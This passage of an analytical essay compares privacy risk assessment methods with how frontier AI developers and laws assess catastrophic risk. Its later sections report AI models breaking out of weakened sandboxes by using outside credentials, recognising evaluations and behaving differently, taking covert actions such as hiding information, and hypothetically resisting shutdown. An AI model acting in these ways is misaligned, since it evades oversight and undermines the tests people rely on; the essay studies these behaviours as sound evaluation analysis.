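The EU Code requires the developer to assess the risk of such a campaign. It lists cyber offense as a specified risk and includes in its description the use of a model to scale up attacks, with no damage threshold and no exception for attacks that people direct. The practical difference between the Code and the state laws may be modest, because a developer that tests a model for one enormous attack will learn something about its ability to carry out small ones. But the state laws would require the developer to report only its conclusions about catastrophic risk, as those laws define it.

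Many small cyberattacks that add up to a large loss resemble risk accretion in privacy. A privacy analyst who dismisses small harms without considering their total is exercising discretion, but a developer that does the same with small cyberattacks may simply be applying the definition that legislators wrote, so a regulator would have little basis for objecting.

Suppose a government and its suppliers slowly lose control by handing more decisions to AI agents each year. After ten years, nobody can switch the agents off without stopping hospitals and power stations, but no agent has disobeyed and nobody has been hurt. The state laws would not require a developer to assess this risk, because it involves no single incident, no qualifying injury or damage, and no model evading the control of the people who willingly depend on it. The developer would, however, have to assess the risk that an agent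 might cause a deadly blackout by resisting a shutdown.

The Code requires an assessment if the developer's own model could become impossible to shut down reliably, whether suddenly or gradually. Its requirements are less clear if the dependence is spread over several companies' models, each of which its developer could still switch off. A signatory would have to consider this case under its duty to look for other risks, but it could then argue that the danger comes from its customers' choices and is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Code also treats speed as one sign that a risk is systemic. A gradual risk lacks that sign but can still qualify.

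As a last case, suppose a software firm builds an agent on a developer's model and sells it to water utilities. The agent miscalculates a chemical dose, and the water seriously injures 60 people. The state laws still cover this risk even though another company built the agent, because the developer's model materially contributed to the harm.

The state laws don't seem to require a developer to assess the risk of this accident, even though it could hurt more than 50 people. A wrong dose is not a cyberattack, the listed crimes generally require more than a mistake, and the agent did not evade anyone's control. The laws would require an assessment if the developer could foresee the agent breaking into another utility's network on its own and poisoning the same number of people.

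The Code's signatories are supposed to consider other software that may foreseeably incorporate their model. They must test the model with tools and a setup that match those of the products they expect. The examples they must draw on include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, so a signatory would have to consider the water accident. It would have to analyze the risk in full only if it concluded that the risk was systemic.

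### Closed and open lists

The state laws' closed list is easier to check. A reader can see whether a framework addresses biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers know in advance what the law expects. But the statutes don't expressly require a capability threshold for each kind of conduct, so a developer whose framework hardly mentions one kind could say it considers that risk immaterial.

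A closed list also goes out of date more easily. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The definitions in transparency laws have the same problem, because they would not cover a new kind of catastrophe until legislators amended them. California's annual review of definitions does not have to include "catastrophic risk." Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' laws, but their first reports are not due until January 2028 and January 2029.

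Under an open list, a developer can't ignore a new danger just because nobody has named it. The Code also requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, so the regulator can raise a new risk without amending the text. But if a signatory leaves a risk out, the Commission may have to argue whether its impact would be "significant," much as PRAM's auditor has to argue about dignity.

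The Code reduces this problem by combining an open duty with four risks that no signatory can drop. That seems better than either kind of list alone, although the open duty will matter only if the Commission is willing to challenge omissions. The experts who led the drafting recommended updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and allowing emergency changes.

Frontier developers have less room than privacy analysts to decide which kinds of harm count. An analyst using PRAM can give dignity almost no weight, but a developer can't decide that deaths from a biological weapon don't count, and in the US it can't change the threshold of 50 people. But developers have about as much room as analysts to interpret words such as "material," "meaningful" and "significant." Harmful manipulation is especially close to PRAM's loss of self-determination, because both depend on where legitimate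 influence ends. A US developer that wants to leave biological weapons out of its assessment can still argue that its model would not materially contribute to an attack, and that argument depends on how the developer estimates the risk.

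## Likelihood and impact: how the scores are made

After an assessor draws the system boundary and chooses which harms to consider, someone has to estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be. In PRAM, assessors score both and combine the scores with a fixed formula. Frontier developers rarely use a formula. They test what a model can do, add other evidence and expert judgment, and usually express the result in a word such as "low."

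### PRAM's arithmetic

Worksheet 3 begins with likelihood, defined as the "probability that a data action will become problematic for representative or typical individuals" (quoted in Balsa). The analyst rates the likelihood of each potential problem from 1 to 10.

The analyst then scores impact. NIST recognizes that organizations may find it hard to measure the effect on individuals, so it lets them use their own costs instead of that effect or alongside it. The worksheet names four kinds:

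- noncompliance costs, such as fines and litigation
- direct business costs, such as lost revenue
- reputational costs, such as damage to the brand
- internal culture costs, such as lower employee morale

The analyst scores each of the four costs from 1 to 10 and adds the scores to get the problem's impact, which can reach 40. An organization may add other kinds of cost, which raises the maximum. The problem's risk score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. If one data action could cause several problems, the analyst adds their risk scores to get the data action's score.

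To score impact, the worksheet adds up the costs of a single problem. It combines different problems only after multiplying each one's impact by its likelihood. Balsa's example instead adds a loss of trust of 7 and a loss of autonomy of 5 to get an impact of 12. But the instruction Balsa quotes is to add values "per potential problem," and trust and autonomy are two problems. A table in the Open University course material also describes PRAM's impact scale as cumulative across the four costs.

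Balsa's objection still applies at that later stage, because adding the scores assumes that a loss of dignity scored 5 is as serious as a loss of liberty scored 5, and that two losses together are as bad as the sum of the two separately. Balsa knows of no evidence for either assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose the analyst compares two of the news site's data actions. Action A sends the advertising network a record of every article a reader opens, and the analyst worries that an insurer could use this record to discriminate. Action B uses the same reading history to recommend articles on the news site itself, and the analyst worries that readers who notice will start avoiding sensitive subjects, which is a loss of self-determination.

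| Data action | Likelihood | Noncompliance | Direct business | Reputation | Internal culture | Impact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: records sent to the network | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 22 | 4 × 22 = 88 |
| B: recommendations on the site | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 × 10 = 70 |

Action A has the higher score, so the site would deal with the advertising network first. If the analyst had given A a likelihood of 3, its score would have been 66, and the site would have dealt with its recommendations first. An auditor would struggle to prove that the right number was 4.

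The analyst can also reverse the order without changing any of these numbers. A reader who avoids sensitive articles has arguably lost some trust in the newspaper too, and the catalog lists loss of trust as a separate problem. If the analyst enters both problems with a likelihood of 7 and an impact of 10, B's total doubles to 140. The formula gives this total whether readers suffer two distinct harms or the two entries count the same harm twice.

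Rankings are less fragile when the scores are far apart. If A had scored 300 and B 20, moving one likelihood by a point would not have changed their order. An organization acting in good faith could change each score slightly to see whether the order changes, and an auditor could ask for the results.

### Whose risk the score describes

Likelihood in PRAM refers to a typical individual, so the analyst has to decide who that is. Balsa describes two approaches. An organization could choose the people who matter most to its business, for example by age, spending or loyalty, or it could choose the people who usually suffer the harm. The second approach is more rigorous but circular, because the analyst would have to assess everyone's risk to find out who those people are.

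The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose 2 percent of the newspaper's readers have diabetes, and half of those will eventually pay more for insurance because of the tracking. The typical reader doesn't have diabetes, so has no such risk. The average risk across all readers is 1 percent, and the risk for a reader with diabetes is 50 percent. An analyst who treats each point as 10 percent would probably score the likelihood as 1 for the typical reader or the average, and 5 for a reader with diabetes.

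In presentation slides, NIST has also described likelihood as the chance of a problem for a "representative set of individuals." This wording makes it a little harder to ignore a vulnerable minority, since the set could include readers with diabetes alongside healthy ones, but the organization still chooses the set.

People also differ in how well they can cope with the same harm. Balsa notes that wealthy or technically skilled people can hire a lawyer or protect themselves in advance. Some of the people affected may not be users, and a company that considers only its own customers would overlook them. Clearview AI, for example, collected photographs from social media and the web to develop facial recognition. The immediate outcry concerned the people in the photographs, but the technology could also do serious harm to people who aren't in the database when someone later uses it on them.

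NIST anticipated some of the difficulty of estimating likelihood. The draft of NISTIR 8062, *Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information Systems* (Garcia, Lefkovitz and Lightman, 2015), suggested that an agency could draw on surveys, focus groups and experience from similar cases. This is a useful reply to the criticism that analysts have to invent their numbers. A newspaper could ask readers whether they know about the advertising network and whether it would change what they read, and an auditor could check the survey.

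But a survey doesn't produce a likelihood by itself. If 30 percent of readers say tracking would bother them, the analyst still has to decide whether being bothered counts as a problem and how many of those readers would have that problem. Readers can't report harms they don't know about. The organization also chooses the questions and the people who answer them.

### Company costs in place of harm to people

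Letting organizations count their own costs when they score impact has practical advantages. A privacy team may find it easier to persuade managers with an estimate of fines and lost customers than with an estimate of lost dignity. These costs are also more tangible, which makes them easier to discuss in financial terms.

Company costs reflect harm to people only if that harm comes back to the company, so they understate the harms that victims are least able to detect. Suppose the reader with diabetes pays $500 more a year for insurance and never learns why. The reader doesn't complain, cancel the subscription or sue, so the newspaper's costs are close to zero. If the reader discovered the cause and told a journalist, the same $500 would produce a high score.

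Balsa adds that a powerful company can pass many of its costs on to society, citing Google's and Facebook's hold over online advertising. The choice of measure also affects the remedy. If the analyst scores damage to the company's reputation, a public relations campaign can reduce the score without protecting anyone's privacy. Lobbying for weaker privacy rules could similarly reduce the expected fines.

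PRAM does not require this substitution, and a careful organization can score the effect on individuals directly. NIST was aware of the issue, since it asked reviewers of the 2015 draft whether organizations should assess impact for individuals alone. But the current worksheet still permits company costs "in lieu of" direct assessment, so an auditor can't object merely because an organization used them.

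Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois make this substitution harder because they define catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A developer can't rate a biological attack as minor just because it expects to avoid a lawsuit.

### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

PRAM's scores form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distances between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may be a second or a minute behind the winner. A likelihood of 7 is higher than a likelihood of 4, but the scores don't show by how much.

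The results of multiplication depend on those distances. If a score of 4 stands for a probability of 40 percent and 7 stands for 70 percent, multiplying each impact in the example by its probability gives 8.8 for data action A and 7 for data action B. If 4 stands for 5 percent and 7 for 50 percent, the results are 1.1 for A and 5 for B. A score of 7 means a higher probability than a score of 4 under both interpretations, but A ranks higher under the first and B ranks higher under the second.

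An organization could solve part of this problem by writing down what probability each likelihood score represents, though the impact scores would still be ranks. PRAM permits any scale as long as the organization uses the same one throughout, so an auditor who reads ten assessments may have to learn ten scales.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the same kind of arithmetic in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell gives a level of risk. Cox showed that such grids can give identical ratings to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They are least reliable when the most harmful events are also the rarest. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless," leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

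A matrix from Fleming College in Canada shows how this can happen. It multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. The lowest likelihood covers everything below 1 percent, and the next covers chances up to 30 percent. The highest impact covers every financial loss above $3.5 million. Consider two risks:

- A 2 percent chance of losing $4 million scores 2 × 5 = 10. The expected loss, which is the probability times the amount, is $80,000.
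- A 0.9 percent chance of losing $4 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5. The expected loss is $36 million.

The matrix rates the first risk twice as high as the second, although the second has an expected loss 450 times as large. This hardly matters to a college, which is unlikely to lose $4 billion, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who copied the scale for risks without such a limit on losses.

Precise-looking numbers don't help without evidence to support them. Cronk and Shapiro write in *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis* that rigorous qualitative analysis is arguably preferable to quantitative analysis that lacks rigor. They propose a more careful quantitative method. The Open University table describes one that replaces single scores with ranges of possible values and runs Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and shows how the results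 vary. The assessor still needs a basis for the ranges, but the reader can see how uncertain the assessor is.

### Rare events with enormous harm

Frontier AI laws are mainly about events that are probably rare and would be extremely harmful, which is where a short scale works worst. Suppose an assessor uses a scale whose lowest likelihood covers every probability below 1 percent, and considers an event that would kill a million people:

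| Probability | Expected deaths | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1 percent | Nearly 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |

The expected death toll varies by a factor of nearly 10,000, but the score stays the same. A developer that wanted a better-looking assessment would therefore have no reason to pay for a safeguard that lowered the probability from 0.9 percent to 1 in 100,000, even though it would prevent 8,990 expected deaths.

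Adding levels at the bottom of the scale, each a tenth as probable as the one above, would solve the problem only in theory, because assessors would have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Nobody has the records to do this for either AI catastrophes or privacy harms.

### What frontier developers measure

Developers usually start with capability tests, which measure how many of the tasks in a dangerous project a model can complete, such as finding flaws in software or solving problems in a virology laboratory. A poor result can be strong evidence of safety if the testers gave the model good tools and enough time, because a model that can't do the work can't help much with it. As models improve, it is becoming harder to argue that they are safe on these grounds. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities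 of any model it had released.

A high score on a capability test shows only that the model could contribute to harm. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one, whether the developer's safeguards would stop them, and what else they would need besides the model. The risk that a model will misbehave on its own depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities.

Trials with novices come closer to measuring the danger itself. Researchers split people without specialist training into two groups, give one group access to an AI model, and compare how well the groups perform a task. Balsa observes that measuring privacy harms may require exposing people to them. The novice trials have a similar problem. Researchers can't let volunteers build a biological weapon, so they have them write plans or do harmless laboratory work instead.

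The choice of substitute affects the result. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much.

The research organization Active Site found a much less clear effect in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices did physical laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that the models made success on a typical task about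 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the novices' success or reduced it by a quarter.

These results are compatible, because the trials used different models and tasks, and writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. But a developer could emphasize the written plans to be cautious or the laboratory work to be reassuring. Both trials also used models from 2025, so they can't establish how much a model from late 2026 would help.

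Those designing a trial must also decide who the typical attacker is, much as those using PRAM must decide who the typical reader is. There are many novices, but a model might be more dangerous when used by a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. A trial with novices could miss that danger completely.

### How Anthropic turned evidence into a rating

Anthropic's 2026 reports on misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend, show how such evidence becomes a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argues for a conclusion about the risk of sabotage by a model through a series of claims, rather than calculating that risk. The first claim is about what to expect before testing the model, given experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing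 coherently or subtly misaligned models. The second is that Anthropic found no dangerous coherent goals in the model itself and only limited, context-dependent misalignment.

The strength of an argument like this depends on what each test covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A reader who thought the testing had covered the whole system would have trusted the result too much.

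Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, rated the alignment risk "very low." The rating in the executive summary was originally "low," until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on June 25 to match the detailed section. The correction was probably trivial, but readers could have noticed the mistake more easily if each word had stood for a range of probabilities.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The "low" rating thus reflects both an estimate of the risk and Anthropic's confidence in that estimate. PRAM's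 likelihood score does not record confidence, so an analyst enters the same 4 whether the estimate comes from a large survey or a guess.

Anthropic published a less favorable rating after receiving unwelcome evidence, which gives some reason to think the ratings are not purely performative. But the system card's summary gives no probability for "low" or "very low," so readers can see the direction of the change but not its size.

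Anthropic rated a second risk, from AI that automates AI research, as "low" for the 5.1 models. It reasoned that the models remained well below the ability of its human researchers and were speeding up its research in line with existing trends, and it cited outside testing by METR that was consistent with this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the August report, compares scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. No formula converts these scores into a level of risk, so somebody at Anthropic had to judge what Model 2's higher score meant.

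The rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how little readers can learn from a verbal scale about a change in behavior. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from this model as "low," which is worse than the "very low" that Mythos 5 received in June. Yet *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported an improvement in tests that used a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

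The rating and the test results may reasonably differ, because the rating covers much more than this one test and the incidents over the summer had made Anthropic less certain about all its evidence. A more capable model could also do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Still, a reader who had only the two words would conclude that the newer model was more dangerous, which is the opposite of what the test results alone suggest.

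Intelligence agencies faced the same problem decades ago. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. US intelligence agencies now attach percentages to such phrases, but under their 2015 standard the lowest range, "almost no chance," means 1 to 5 percent. That would be alarmingly high for an event that could kill a million people, so developers would need terms for much smaller probabilities.

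### Attempts to calculate AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) tried to estimate these probabilities directly in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent assuming an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards that included screening synthetic DNA orders and protecting models against misuse, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

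For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the increase in annual probability from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would raise expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. A government can use numbers like these to compare the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent, which it can't do with ratings of "low" and "very low". But the numbers are medians of opinions that varied widely, and the experts had a poor sense of how quickly AI was advancing. Most expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but testing suggested that one of OpenAI's models had already reached it by April 2025.

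Another approach divides the risk into parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts and AI models playing the role of experts estimated how AI with different scores on two hacking benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

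Unlike PRAM's ranks, these factors are quantities, so it is valid to multiply them. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. But the uncertainties multiply too. If the true value of each of the four factors could be three times as high or a third as high, the most pessimistic total is 6,561 times the most optimistic. The extremes rarely coincide, so a simulation will usually give a narrower range, but that range can still be too wide to determine whether a model is safe to release.

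A developer could also exploit this kind of model by choosing optimistic experts or leaving out a type of attack. But such choices are easier to find in the model than in a general judgment that the risk is "low," and only the model lets critics recalculate the result with different numbers. For example, a critic who believes that 200 people would attempt an attack, not 100, can change that number and see how the result changes.

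None of the laws requires developers to do these calculations. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but it accepts verbal ratings and risk matrices as well as numerical estimates. A signatory could therefore comply by using a matrix that has the faults Cox described, unless the Commission decided that the method was inadequate for the risk being assessed.

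### When a model suspects a test

Test results are useful evidence of risk only if the model would behave similarly outside the test. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

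Earlier research suggests that a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions such as hiding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in one model, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the test.

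A model that rarely misbehaves in tests could still behave very differently outside them if it often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test scenarios, suspects a test in 960 of them, and misbehaves in 31, which is the 3.1 percent rate from Anthropic's sandbox tests. If suspicion has no effect, the model would also misbehave about 3 percent of the time in real use. But all 31 cases could have occurred among the 40 scenarios in which it suspected nothing, a rate of 78 percent. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96 percent and 3.1 percent figures come from different tests.

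Developers can narrow this range by reporting separate rates for scenarios in which the model did and did not show signs of suspecting a test, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic or study records of ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associated with recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, misbehavior increased in some cases.

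Privacy assessors don't have this problem with the systems they examine, since a tracking cookie works the same way whether or not anyone is auditing it. To interpret a frontier model's test results, readers now also need to know how often the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic disclosed the problem, but none of the three US state laws specifically requires developers to report this rate.

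## Acceptable risk: who sets the limit

After a risk is rated, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable before choosing whether to go ahead. The organization using PRAM makes that decision itself. Frontier developers mostly do the same, within limits they wrote themselves.

### Ranking risks without a limit

In the earlier example, the news site would deal with the advertising network's tracking, which scored 88, before its own recommendations, which scored 70. The order would be the same if both scores were four times as high. As Balsa points out, PRAM has no score at which an organization should give up an operation. The organization is asked for its risk tolerance in Worksheet 1, but the news site could set this just above its highest score.

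PRAM also leaves out benefits. It has no step for identifying operations that are too expensive to make safe or that bring too little benefit to justify any risk. Even a careful comparison of risks and benefits would have to consider who gets which. The cookie earns money for the newspaper now, while a reader with diabetes may pay higher insurance premiums because of it years later. Balsa considers this kind of comparison political, although organizations present it as a calculation.

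Better engineering can't settle the matter either. A privacy engineer could redesign the tracking so that fewer companies see each reader's data, but that wouldn't answer an objection to profiling readers at all. Roger Clarke, whose history of impact assessments Balsa draws on, complained that the field had no way to decide whether a system should exist.

Balsa contrasts this with the mandatory standards that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets for drinking water and air. The federal limit for arsenic in drinking water is 10 parts per billion. A utility whose water averages 12 parts per billion over a year has broken the rule, even if it considers the excess harmless. The limit is still a political choice, since the EPA's health goal is zero and it chose 10 after weighing costs against benefits. But a public agency made that choice, and the utility can't change it.

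### Alternatives to the organization's own limit

Privacy could have limits of the same kind. Balsa suggests that an independent body under democratic control, such as a data protection authority, would have to set acceptable levels of privacy risk, and organizations could then assess whether they exceed those levels. Balsa doubts that this would work yet. Lost dignity, unlike arsenic, has no reliable measure, so a newspaper could comply with a limit of 50 by scoring its cookie at 49.

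Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, analysts judge a flow of information by the established norms of its setting, without scores. Patients expect confidentiality, so they tell doctors intimate things that help the doctors treat them. Balsa imagines a doctor who sells an employer the news that an employee has the flu. An analyst using a risk assessment might approve the sale, because the disclosure would seldom do the patient much harm. Under contextual integrity, the sale is wrong because it breaks confidentiality, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the harm. At the news site, the analyst would ask whether people who open a newspaper expect an advertising network to learn what they read.

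Balsa regards such norms as the result of a kind of risk assessment that society carried out over a long time by trial and error. The theory is therefore conservative, as Nissenbaum acknowledges. Some norms survive because they suit powerful people, and new technologies may not have settled norms. The theory would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there has been little time to develop norms about who may use a system that finds security flaws by itself.

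Balsa also cites Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy who defends precaution. Stirling argues that when the evidence is uncertain, policymakers should give the benefit of the doubt to human health and the environment over economic interests. Under this approach, a lack of proof that the cookie hurts readers would not be enough to let the news site install it. Stirling does not claim that precaution removes the need for argument and politics. A regulator would still have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, but the company would bear the consequences if that evidence were missing.

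### How safety frameworks set limits

Frontier developers do more than PRAM requires by writing down some limits in advance. Their safety frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical," in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards while it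 develops a Critical model, and must halt development until it has specified them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds, including the automation of AI research and the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it commits only to its own plans.

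Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels," and Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of them. If the model reaches one, Google must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

The three companies specify when they will add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterward. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google has to make it "acceptable," and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. If drinking water worked this way, a utility that found arsenic would have to install a filter, but could decide for itself how much arsenic could remain.

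OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision had strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework describes possible evidence, such as experts' attempts to get past a filter, only as illustrations. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

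Management makes the final judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and then inform the board.

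Anthropic's policy requires each of the company's risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which fills one gap that Balsa found in PRAM. But Anthropic itself weighs the benefits against the risks, and it receives much of the benefit.

### When a competitor releases a similar model

A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers without making anyone safer, if a rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards. All three frameworks take this into account.

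OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether its remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

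Anthropic rewrote its whole policy to address this problem in February 2026. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate safeguards were in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and that one executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

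Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their protection. If Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one of those competitors can't make the argument, it has no obligation to wait, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

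This reasoning resembles the newspaper's claim that its cookie makes a negligible difference. If five developers release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release adds little danger because the other four models are available. Each may be right, even though the five releases together create the danger.

The developers have a better excuse than the newspaper, because a cautious company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others build the technology. OpenAI's conditions also keep it from becoming the least careful developer, but a careless rival can still lower OpenAI's standard.

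GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers could use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Balsa reached a similar conclusion about privacy.

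### Changing the limits

Developers also revise their frameworks often. The main changes since early 2025 went in both directions:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion from the risks it tracks; set conditions for adjusting safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards must stop |
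| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation; described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral commitment to stop; added public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower thresholds that trigger action earlier; raised its security standard for misuse risks |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Adopted a separate framework for legal compliance |
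| July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefined its AI research threshold |

Google DeepMind's latest revision made its framework stricter. An update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes new "tracked" levels, which are meant to catch significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds that the higher security standard covers threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

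Other changes are harder to judge, because a company might make them either to correct a bad rule or to loosen an inconvenient one. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before first applying it to a new model. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Anthropic (2026) also publicly records that in 2024 it completed some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.

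Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its AI research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed is a demanding condition because progress compounds. If better algorithms and more computing power normally increase effective computing power ninefold each year, the pace has doubled only when one year brings two years' growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

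In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." These clarifications may all be reasonable, but Anthropic made them as its models approached the threshold. In February it had written that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models met an earlier version of the threshold.

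In May 2026, OpenAI made its *Frontier Governance Framework* its official framework under California's SB 53. The document also publicly summarizes the framework OpenAI uses for the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as its own approach. Anthropic similarly calls its policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate document. A company that breaks only its voluntary framework may therefore not be violating SB 53's duty to follow its official one, although a misleading statement about its safeguards could still be illegal.

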